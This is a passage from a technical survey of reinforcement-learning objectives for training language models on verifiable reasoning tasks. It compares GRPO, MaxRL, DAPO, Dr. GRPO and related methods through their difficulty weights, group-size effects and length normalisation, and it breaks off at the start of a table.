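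The objectives also differ in how much an improvement counts at different success rates. Going from 5% to 10% on one question raises the average success rate exactly as much as going from 50% to 55% on another. The first improvement raises GRPO's objective, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, 1.9 times as much as the second. The ratio is 7.3 for $\log p$ and 3.7 for the log-odds. On easy questions, going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 5% to 10% under both GRPO's objective and the log-odds. Under $\log p$, it counts little more than half as much as going from 50% to 55%.

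Statisticians have long used the function $2\arcsin\sqrt{\cdot}$ as a variance-stabilizing transform for success rates. An observed success rate is noisier near 50% than near 0% or 100%. With 100 attempts, its standard deviation is 0.05 at a true rate of 50% and 0.022 at 5%. After the transformation, the standard deviation is about 0.1 in both cases. GRPO therefore measures progress on each question in units of that question's sampling noise. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this makes training more stable.

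The constant that prevents division by zero weakens the effect, but at its usual tiny values it makes almost no difference. If the constant were 0.5, a question with a 5% success rate would count only 1.4 times as much as one with a 50% success rate. Davis and Recht show that the implied objective approaches $p$ as the constant grows.

### Choosing an objective first

The calculation also runs backwards. Thrampoulidis and colleagues start from any increasing function $F$ of the success rate and obtain the advantage

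$$\hat A_i = F'(\hat p)\,(R_i - \hat p),$$

where $\hat p = k/G$ is the success rate observed in the group. A designer can thus decide how much each improvement is worth and read off the training rule.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues use this to explain a common heuristic, which multiplies GRPO's advantages by $1 - \hat p$ to give easy questions less weight. The difficulty weight becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 4.36 at a 5% success rate, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. The implied objective is $\arcsin\sqrt p + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Its second term is the standard deviation of the reward, which is largest when the policy answers correctly half the time. They interpret this term as a regularizer that preserves some probability for alternative solutions.

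Replacing $p$ by $\hat p$ generally introduces statistical bias, because $\hat p$ depends on the response being scored. Davis and Recht partly avoid this bias by making each response's weight depend on how many of the *other* responses are correct. For some objectives, this removes the bias completely. One example is pass@2, the probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^2$ and has a difficulty weight of $2(1-p)$. Each correct response gets a weight of twice the fraction of wrong answers among the others, and each wrong response gets a weight of zero. In a group of eight, a lone success gets a weight of 2, while seven successes get $2/7$ each. The other responses are independent of the one being scored, so the average update is exactly the gradient of pass@2. For other smooth objectives, the same method gives an approximation that improves with group size.

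All of these results assume on-policy samples and right-or-wrong rewards. Clipping and a KL penalty break the exact correspondence with an objective.

### Dividing by the mean: MaxRL

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) propose the third row of the table as a training method called MaxRL. Supervised learning normally maximizes the log-probability of the correct answer, and they argue that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong checker should do the same. They say reinforcement learning maximizes $p$ instead of $\log p$ only because one cannot differentiate through the sampling of a response.

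To connect the two, they expand the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $k$ counts attempts, and $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. One minus this probability is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Taking the gradient of both sides gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k.$$

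The first term alone is the ordinary gradient of the success rate. Each further term adds some interest in succeeding at least once in more attempts. The $k$-th term contributes $(1-p)^{k-1}$ to the difficulty weight, and stopping after $T$ terms gives a weight of

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

Seven terms give 1.98 of the full weight of 2 for a question with a 50% success rate, but only 6.0 of 20 for one with a 5% success rate, because rare successes matter mainly when there are many attempts.

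The average score of correct responses is $\nabla_\theta p / p = \nabla_\theta \log p$, so one can estimate this gradient by sampling $G$ responses and averaging the scores of the correct ones. REINFORCE without a baseline divides the same sum by $G$ instead of the number of successes. Tajwar and colleagues proved that averaging over the successes, with no update when there are none, gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the sum truncated at $T = G$. Adding responses to a group usually only reduces noise, but in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to $\log p$.

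In practice they also subtract the average score of the whole group to reduce noise, and they skip groups with no success. The advantage becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R},$$

which differs from GRPO's only in the divisor, and the truncation moves to $T = G - 1$. The update factor is $1 - k/G$. For one, four and seven correct responses out of eight, it is 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125. MaxRL therefore does what readers often attribute to GRPO: it pushes hardest on the questions that the model almost never solves, provided it solves them at least once. *ANCORA* (2026), a self-play method for verifiable reasoning, uses the same advantage and notes that a single success in eight counts eight times as much as in plain REINFORCE.

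The log objective has another interpretation. Let $\pi^+$ be the policy restricted to its correct responses and rescaled so that their probabilities sum to 1. Each correct response is $1/p$ times as likely under $\pi^+$ as under the policy itself, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \log\frac1p = -\log p,$$

as *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows. Maximizing $\log p$ is thus the same as closing the gap between the policy and its own correct answers. If the training data instead came from a fixed set of correct solutions $q_x$, the divergence would have a second part, $\mathrm{KL}(q_x \,\|\, \pi^+)$, which charges the policy for preferring different correct solutions from those in the data. MaxRL leaves that choice to the policy.

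Davis and Recht are less convinced that likelihood justifies the logarithm, because $\log p$ is a true log-likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues meet this condition by treating the reasoning as a hidden step and only the final answer as the output. This works well for a problem with one numerical answer, but less well for a programming task, where many different programs pass the tests.

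### The MaxRL experiments

In the main experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 1,000 steps used 256 problems, with 16 on-policy responses per problem. They compared MaxRL with GRPO on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva Math.

MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better, and the difference was larger with repeated attempts. At high $k$, models trained with GRPO often had a lower pass@$k$ than their base model, so they could no longer solve some problems that the base model occasionally solved. MaxRL improved pass@$k$ over both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct response, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result.

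MaxRL gives more weight than GRPO to hard questions and less to easy ones, and the comparison does not show which of these changes helped. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's rising weight near $p = 1$ contributes to its loss of pass@$k$ when the data contain many easy questions, but they leave testing this to later work.

Smaller experiments included RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. On randomly generated mazes, a small transformer trained with RLOO and 128 responses per maze did worse than one trained with MaxRL and only four. GRPO with 128 responses did worse than MaxRL with 16. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, where a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over the same data, the ranking depended on when training stopped. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them only after about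 30 passes, but then reached a higher peak.

### Getting closer to the log objective

Later work modifies MaxRL in several ways. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, address the truncation. With $G$ responses and the mean subtracted, MaxRL's average update is

$$\big[1 - (1-p)^{G-1}\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log p.$$

With eight responses, the bracketed term is 0.99 for a question with a 50% success rate but only 0.30 for one with a 5% success rate. The harder question should therefore count 10 times as much as the easier one, but it counts only about three times as much.

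Dividing by the bracket would correct the average but amplify the noise. SERA instead moves responses from easy questions to hard ones until the bracket is about the same for all. Suppose a batch has 16 responses for two questions with success rates of 50% and 5%. Giving two to the first and 14 to the second makes the brackets 0.50 and 0.49. The model then learns from both questions at about half the intended rate, but in the intended proportion. SERA estimates the success rates from earlier passes through the data and rescales the advantages so that a question does not gain weight by having more responses.

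With the same total number of responses, Chen and colleagues' SERA improved on MaxRL mainly when they allowed many attempts per question. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@512 rose by 7.0 percentage points on BeyondAIME and 6.7 on AIME 2025. In an image-classification test where they could compute the exact gradient of the log objective, SERA's sampled updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with that gradient, compared with 0.43 for MaxRL.

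*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the log objective to rewards between 0 and 1. Any threshold turns such a reward into a right-or-wrong one, depending on whether the reward exceeds it. The method, TailRL, maximizes the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. If rewards are already right-or-wrong, every threshold counts the same responses as right, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

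The estimator divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the responses that exceed it. Suppose four responses earn 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Three of them exceed every threshold below 0.2, two exceed those between 0.2 and 0.5, and only the last exceeds those between 0.5 and 1. Their weights before centring are 0, 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72, so the best response has 72% of the total weight, compared with 59% if the rewards were used as weights. On a task of making programs run faster, policies trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the input program.

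### How far to favour hard questions

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, places $p$ and $\log p$ in a family of objectives with difficulty weights $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the plain success rate $p$, $\gamma = 1$ gives $\log p$, and larger values favour hard questions even more. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each objective, and argues that $\gamma = 1$ is a natural boundary but not always the best choice.

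At $\gamma = 1$, the average score of the correct responses gets full weight in the update, regardless of how many responses are correct. Groups with few successes get less weight when $\gamma$ is below 1 and more when it is above 1, even though averages over one or two responses are the noisiest. The best value also depends on the measure of success. If the metric is single-attempt accuracy on the training questions, $\gamma = 0$ is best by definition for a very short step of fixed length, because it follows the gradient of the average success rate. A larger $\gamma$ can do better only over many steps, by making currently hard questions solvable later. Zheng supports the argument with theory and a stylized example, but not with training runs.

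*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) tested a related family of update rules on competitive programming problems. Their update factor is proportional to $p(1-p)^\alpha$, which is largest at a success rate of $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. In large groups, $\alpha = 1$ is the undivided rule and a whole number $\alpha = k$ corresponds to pass@$k$, which multiplies $p(1-p)$ by a difficulty weight of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ to give $k\,p(1-p)^k$.

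The choice of $\alpha$ involves a trade-off between information and noise. The variance of the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is roughly proportional to $1/\big(G\,p(1-p)\big)$, because one of its two terms averages over few responses when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If the useful part of the contrast is equally large for all questions, the best factor is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which favors the undivided rule. If hard questions carry more useful information, a larger $\alpha$ is better.

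Both cases appeared in their runs. A model with 7 billion parameters did better with $\alpha = 2$, and one with 32 billion did better with the undivided rule. The best results came from factors that peaked at success rates between 0.3 and 0.5. This finding seems to conflict with the MaxRL results, since MaxRL's factor has no such peak and keeps growing as the success rate falls, but the tasks and models also differed. Decugis and colleagues conclude that training should put more weight on hard questions at first and less as success rates rise.

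### What the objectives have in common

All four objectives in the table increase with $p$, so for a single question they are all maximized at a success rate of 1. Davis and Recht extend this to any set of questions. If the model can represent a policy that always answers every question correctly, that policy maximizes all of the objectives. They compare choosing an objective to choosing between hinge loss and logistic loss, two ways of penalizing errors when training a classifier. Both losses lead to a perfect separation when a straight boundary can separate the classes. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of the transformations to the plain success rate, and expect the best one to depend on the task.

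Training can still take very different routes to the shared optimum. For the one-parameter policy, with large groups and small steps, the calculated time for a question to go from 5% to 50% under the undivided rule is 6.9 times the time from 30% to 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this ratio to 4.7, by the variance to 3.5, and by the mean to 2.7. If a run ends early, which questions remain unsolved will therefore depend on the divisor.

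The argument also assumes that training reaches the optimum. A question with a success rate of zero never produces a correct response, so it contributes nothing to these updates, whatever its weight. A KL penalty towards a reference model that sometimes answers wrongly also keeps the optimal success rate below 100%, and the best trade-off between reward and penalty then depends on how much the objective increases over the last few percentage points of success rate.

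The strongest assumption is that the model can answer every question. Questions share parameters, so a model of limited capacity may be able to improve on one only by getting worse at another. The difficulty weights then determine which trade-offs are worthwhile. A gain of one percentage point on a question the model answers correctly 5% of the time can offset a loss of up to one point on a question at 50% under the undivided rule, up to 2.3 points under GRPO, and up to 10 points under MaxRL in very large groups. The three can therefore settle on different policies even after unlimited training.

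## Small groups and groups in which every response scores the same

The difficulty weights in the previous section apply to groups large enough that the observed success rate matches the true one. In practice, a group usually has 8 or 16 responses, so in many groups every response scores the same and the group produces no update. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the observed standard deviation is only a rough estimate of the true one. Both problems are worst for very hard and very easy questions.

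### How often a group is unanimous

The responses are independent, so all $G$ of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a unanimous group is therefore

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |
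| 50% | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B on Big-Math. On average, 59% of groups would be unanimous with four responses, 44% with eight, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. When they drew groups of eight directly from the 64 recorded attempts per problem, 43% were unanimous.

All 64 attempts had the same result on 11.2% of the problems, and Bay and Yearick count these problems as unanimous at every group size. This is slightly too pessimistic, because a model with a true success rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time, and a larger group would sometimes include a success.

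The share of groups in which every response scores the same also changes during training. In a simulation of 6,000 one-parameter policies, with starting success rates taken from Big-Math, this share rose towards 100% as the policies learned to answer their questions correctly.

### Small groups weaken the difficulty bias

GRPO's update from a mixed group is $\sigma$ times a contrast that averages $\nabla_\theta p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, however many of the answers are right. With $G$ responses, the difficulty weight is therefore exactly

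$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)},$$

where unanimous groups count as $\sigma = 0$. At $p = 0.05$, the average $\sigma$ is 0.117 with eight responses and 0.218 in a very large group, so the small group delivers only 54% of the large-group update. At $p = 0.5$, it delivers 93%.

Unanimous groups explain only part of this shortfall. At $p = 0.05$, 34% of groups are mixed, but these have larger standard deviations because even one success in eight is above the policy's average. Their $\sigma$ averages 1.6 times the large-group value, which leaves $0.34 \times 1.6 = 0.54$ of the full update. Without the division, the update factor is $\sigma^2$, which averages 2.6 times its large-group value in mixed groups. This makes up for nearly all the unanimous groups and leaves 87.5% of the full update, which is the factor $(G-1)/G$ from using the group mean as the baseline.

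The loss under GRPO is greater for hard questions, so small groups partly undo the extra weight that the division gives them.

| Responses per question | Weight of a question at 5%, relative to one at 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 1.69 |
| Very many | 2.29 |

When each group has two responses, every mixed group has one right and one wrong answer, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation then only doubles the step, and GRPO has no difficulty bias. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update factor with the division and 14.3% without it. This gap is much smaller than the one they calculated for very large groups.

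Bay and Yearick derive a rule for how large a group must be to deliver a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the large-group update, roughly

$$G \ge \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}.$$

By their exact calculation, reaching 95% takes 11 responses at a success rate of 50% and 69 at 5%. They conclude that a uniform group size gives hard questions too little weight. This is true if the goal is GRPO's large-group objective, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, but the smaller weight is an improvement if the goal is the plain success rate.

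In the simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start to 99%, compared with 88% without dividing by $\sigma$. But at the same learning rate, dividing by $\sigma$ also makes every update at least twice as large, which may account for part of the gap.

### The claim that group-relative advantages are biased

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that small groups make a policy learn too little from hard questions. Their theorem compares the estimated advantage $R_i - \bar R$ with the true one, $R_i - p$, in mixed groups only. Leaving out the unanimous groups shifts the average of the baseline:

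$$\mathbb{E}[\bar R \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

In mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, the average baseline is above the true success rate $p$ when $p$ is less than one half and below it when $p$ is greater than one half. At $p = 0.05$ with eight responses per group, the baseline averages 0.149, about three times the true success rate, so the advantages are too low by 0.099 on average. If $p$ is less than $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, the advantages are too low in every mixed group, since even one success puts the group mean above $p$.

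The first version of the paper, from January 2026, calls the group-relative advantage "inherently biased". It leaves out groups in which every response scores the same, arguing that they do not affect training. The current version limits the claim of bias to groups with differing scores and adds that the average error over all groups is zero.

This change removes most of the reason for concern. Unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update, but their frequency determines how often the other groups contribute. The full breakdown for $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$ follows.

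| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Average advantage in mixed groups | 0.83 | −0.145 |
| Chance that its group is mixed | nearly 100% | 30% |
| Average advantage over all groups | 0.83 | −0.044 |
| Ratio to the true advantage | 0.875 | 0.875 |

In mixed groups, a wrong response gets almost three times its proper penalty. But 70% of wrong responses are in unanimous groups and get no penalty, so the average penalty is $7/8$ of its proper value. Correct responses get 0.83 instead of 0.95, which is almost exactly the same fraction, $(G-1)/G$. This fraction is the same for every question, so the average mean-centred update does not underweight hard ones.

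The current version also covers advantages divided by the standard deviation, for which the shortfall does depend on difficulty. At $p = 0.05$, a correct response gets an average advantage of 2.35 in groups of eight and 4.36 in very large groups. The ratio is again 54%, which is the weakening described above. The hard question has less weight than in GRPO's large-group objective but still counts 1.33 times as much as a question at $p = 0.5$.

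Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias in data. From each of two datasets, they took 50 questions with exactly one correct answer in eight attempts, then sampled 128 answers to each. The advantage of the one correct answer was underestimated if fewer than 16 of the 128 were correct. This happened for 24 of the 50 questions from MATH and 15 of the 50 from DAPO-Math-17k, a set of competition-style problems, which is fewer than half in each case. The theorem holds for a known success rate, but one success in eight can also come from an easier question that the model happened to get wrong more often than usual.

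### HA-DW

Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW) as a remedy. It compares the group's observed success rate $\hat p$ with an anchor $C$, a running average of the policy's accuracy over earlier batches. Their formula amounts to multiplying the advantages of correct responses by $\lambda e^{C - \hat p}$ and those of wrong responses by $\lambda e^{\hat p - C}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. With an anchor of 0.5 and one correct response in eight, the factors are 1.45 for the correct response and 0.69 for the wrong ones, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

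This changes how much each question counts. On average, correct responses supply a share $1-p$ of the update from a question with success rate $p$. At a success rate of 5%, that share is 95%, so amplifying the correct responses gives the question more weight. With GRPO's advantages, groups of eight and an anchor of 0.5, HA-DW raises the weight of a question with a 5% success rate from 1.33 to 1.81 times that of a question with a 50% success rate. A question with a 95% success rate gains just as much, because its rare wrong answers get larger penalties. HA-DW therefore restores some of the difficulty bias that small groups remove.

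HA-DW improved average accuracy in all the reported comparisons, across three models and three training methods. For Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, and for Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.6% to 52.5%. On MATH-500, the 4B model improved by 3.4% on the hardest problems and stayed about level on the others. HA-DW also lengthened responses, but it still scored higher when both methods had the same budget of 120 million generated tokens (48.0% versus 46.5%).

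Two further experiments suggest that the reweighting itself produced most of the gain. Fixing the anchor at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, with no history, gave averages between 47.8% and 48.1%. Doubling the group size to 16 cuts the average error in mixed groups at $p = 0.05$ from 0.099 to 0.039, but raised GRPO's average only from 46.5% to 47.0%. If the error were the main problem, larger groups should have helped more.

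### DAPO's dynamic sampling

As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct, so fewer groups in each batch contribute to the update and the gradient becomes noisier. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose responses all score the same and keeps sampling questions until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores.

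Whether this changes the relative weight of questions depends on what replaces a dropped group. Suppose the trainer samples the *same* question again until it gets a mixed group. That question then contributes at every step instead of only some steps, which multiplies its weight by

$$\frac{1}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

With eight responses, the factor is about 3 at a success rate of 5% and 1.01 at 50%. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, resampling unanimous groups in this way raised the success rate on the hardest questions faster than GRPO did, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

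DAPO instead replaces the discarded groups with groups from other questions. If half of the questions have a success rate of 5% and half 50%, only 25% of the groups that survive the filter come from the hard half. Each of these has an average update about three times as large as an unfiltered hard group, since the average no longer includes the zeros. As a result, both kinds of question contribute 1.5 times as much as they would without the filter. DAPO's filter thus acts like a larger batch with a larger step and doesn't change the questions' relative weights. DAPO has no KL penalty in its loss, which would complicate this because the filter would also remove the unanimous groups' contribution to the penalty.

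This also qualifies the claim in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) that DAPO's training is biased towards questions of medium difficulty. The retained groups come mostly from such questions, but the rare groups from hard questions produce larger updates, which offset this imbalance on average. *Reinforce-Ada* is correct that filtering recovers no information about hard questions, and it proposes sampling more responses to them, which makes mixed groups more likely.

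In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite mistake to the first version of *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They treat the larger penalties in mixed groups as an effect of dynamic sampling. At $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, they calculate that filtering multiplies the average advantage of wrong responses by 1.92 and that of correct ones by 1.00. They conclude that the policy learns to avoid wrong answers instead of learning from rare correct ones. But filtering also raises the share of correct responses from 10% to 17.6% and lowers the share of wrong ones from 90% to 82.4%. Multiplying each factor by the relative change in share gives 1.76 for both correct and wrong responses.

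DA3PO doubles the advantages of correct responses when fewer than half the responses in a group are correct. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, its average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5% higher than that of DAPO and the other methods tested. Like HA-DW, DA3PO gives hard questions more weight, so it can help even if the diagnosis that motivated it is wrong.

The evidence on dynamic sampling is mixed. In *DAPO*'s main experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model and 16 responses per question, adding dynamic sampling to the other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. Training also needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy, although each step used more samples. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not add much time, because the few longest responses usually determine how long generation takes.

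*Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, also found dynamic sampling effective, but reports generating three to nine times as many samples for each batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with groups of eight increased computing time per step by over 25%. After about 75 steps, accuracy improved less with dynamic sampling than without it.

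### Choosing the group size

For a fixed number of samples per step, larger groups mean fewer questions. Zhou and colleagues analysed this trade-off using the pairwise form of the leave-one-out gradient. An average over all pairs in a sample is an example of a U-statistic, a kind of estimate whose variance statisticians have known how to decompose since the 1940s. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refined the result into an exact formula for the mean squared error with $B$ questions and $G$ responses to each:

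$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies between questions, $c_2$ is the noise that would remain if the baseline were the true success rate, and $c_3$ is the extra noise from estimating that baseline. With a budget of $N = BG$ responses, the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big],$$

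which is smallest at

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

Zhou and colleagues' earlier approximation lacks the added 1. If every question has its own one-parameter policy, $c_3$ is about twice $c_1$ and the best group size is only 2.4, because more answers to one question give no information about the parameters of the others. In language models, the sampling noise is much larger relative to the differences between questions. Gong and colleagues estimated the ratio after 150 training steps, using only the parameters in the last four blocks of each network.

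| Training questions | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Converting numbers between bases | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.2 | 6.3 |
| Prime factorization | 40.9 | 7.4 |
| GSM8K | 290.9 | 18.1 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507.3 | 23.5 |

The error stays close to its minimum over a wide range of group sizes. On GSM8K, $c_2$ is slightly larger than $c_3$ and does not depend on how one splits the budget. The error is therefore only 4% above the minimum with groups of 8 and about 10% above it with groups of 64. It is 19% above the minimum with groups of 4 and 73% above it with groups of 2.

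The formula covers the on-policy gradient without division by the standard deviation, so it leaves out the effect of group size on GRPO's difficulty weights. It also uses the same number of responses for every question, although questions with very high or low success rates need more responses to produce a group with different scores.

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory first by measuring gradient errors on 500 arithmetic questions for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. With groups of eight responses, the error was close to the error obtained using the true value function as the baseline, and with 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step and group sizes from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 gave the highest average accuracy over five runs at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most of the differences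 between group sizes were not statistically significant.

On MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter model and one run per setting, the best group size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 responses and 128 for a budget of 4,096. Zhou and colleagues call the optimum universal because their formula does not include the budget, and they suspect that the limited number of questions caused the shift to 128. The shift could also be noise, since at the smallest budget groups of four scored 76.8%, groups of eight 74.9% and groups of 16 77.5%.

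The constants depend on the policy, and Gong and colleagues found that the best group size differs between datasets and changes during training. They therefore re-estimate it about every 50 steps from a separate sample. Because $c_1$ is small, an unbiased estimate of it can be zero or negative, which would lead them to choose the largest group allowed. Their method avoids this by adding a margin for estimation error, and it lengthened training by 7% to 10%.

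With the adaptive size, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.1% over ten mathematics benchmarks. The best fixed size, 64, gave 44.5%, while 16 gave 44.2% and 8 gave 43.7%. Groups of 32 gave only 41.4%, although the error formula predicts a smooth curve between 16 and 64. Differences between individual runs are therefore probably larger than the advantage of the adaptive size over the best fixed size.

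## Dividing the loss by response length

GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens before it averages over the group, so every token gets the response's advantage divided by the response's length. With $s_i$ for the score of response $i$, the group's update is

$$\frac1G \sum_i \hat A_i\, \frac{s_i}{|o_i|}.$$

REINFORCE has no such factor. To see the factor's effect, suppose a question has a success rate of 0.25 and its answers are either 100 or 1,000 tokens long. With the success rate as baseline and no division by the standard deviation, each token's score is multiplied by the following numbers.

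| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.0075 | +0.00075 |
| Wrong answer | −0.0025 | −0.00025 |

The update reinforces correct answers and discourages wrong ones ten times as strongly when they are short as when they are long. Training therefore pushes toward shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

### The implied objective

The length of a given response does not depend on the parameters, so the log-derivative identity works with $(R-b)/|o|$ in place of the reward. With $b$ held fixed, the average update is

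$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R}{|o|}\right] - b\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\right].$$

When the loss is divided by response length, the baseline no longer cancels out of the expected gradient. If $b$ is 0, only correct answers contribute, and the policy learns to give short ones. A positive $b$ also pushes the policy towards longer responses, whether or not they are correct. GRPO's group mean behaves like a baseline of $p$, apart from the constant factor $(G-1)/G$.

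Splitting the average into correct and wrong answers shows what the update does. Let $\ell_+$ be the average of $1/|o|$ over correct answers and $\ell_-$ the average over wrong ones. At $b = p$, the update equals

$$\big[(1-p)\,\ell_+ + p\,\ell_-\big]\, \nabla_\theta p \;+\; p(1-p)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_+ - \nabla_\theta \ell_-\big).$$

The first term raises the success rate, but it gives less weight to questions with long responses. If one question's responses are all ten times as long as another's, it gets a tenth of the weight. Since hard questions tend to need longer responses, this partly offsets the extra weight they get from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The second term shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, even when this doesn't change the success rate.

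### Why the average length can go either way

Both halves of the second term have the same weight, $p(1-p)$. Correct answers are rarer in the example, but each has an advantage three times as large, so the two kinds of answer have equal total weight before the division by length. We can't tell from the formula whether shortening the correct answers or lengthening the wrong ones will affect the average more.

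The effect of dividing by length can depend on the optimization method and the success rate $p$. Suppose a softmax policy has one parameter for each of four responses: a short and a long correct one, and a short and a long wrong one. Suppose also that short and long are equally likely among the correct responses and among the wrong ones. With the division by length, one small step of ordinary gradient ascent raises the average length when $p$ is below 0.5 and lowers it when $p$ is above 0.5, while a step of natural policy gradient leaves it unchanged at every success rate. Without the division, neither method changes the average length.

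In a language model, the same parameters also control both tendencies. The model generates most of a response before anything shows whether the final answer will be right, so a habit that lengthens wrong answers, such as rechecking each step, will probably lengthen correct ones too. Determining the net effect requires experiments.

### How the division entered common code

Liu and colleagues write PPO's objective as a sum over the tokens of a response, without dividing by the number of tokens. But all five open-source implementations of PPO for language models that they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided by response length, a mismatch between formula and code that predates GRPO.

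They suspect the division by response length came from pretraining. Pretraining software packs text into sequences of a fixed length, so averaging the loss over tokens divides it by a constant and helps numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by a length that varies between responses.

The finding also weakens some apparent confirmations of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced its steadily growing responses with PPO, but their code divided the loss by response length, as GRPO does, so their results do not rule out that division as a cause of the growth.

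At least one of the five libraries has since changed its default. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that verl now averages over all tokens together instead of within each response. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises readers to check which kind of average their training software uses before trusting the published formula.

### The Dr. GRPO experiments

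Dr. GRPO replaces $|o_i|$ with a constant, such as the maximum response length in tokens. The choice of constant only rescales the gradient. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so its average update is exactly proportional to the gradient of the success rate.

Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set. At first, responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward later improved more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

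A similar pattern appeared with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, accuracy and response length rose together, which could look like the emergence of long reasoning. Length grew less under Dr. GRPO.

These runs show that GRPO's divisions can lengthen responses without making them more accurate. They don't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also removes the other division, and they don't show that the bias caused most of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. Liu and colleagues also measured responses to 500 MATH questions from R1-Zero and its base model, and the results suggest a further cause.

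| Average length in characters | Base model | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
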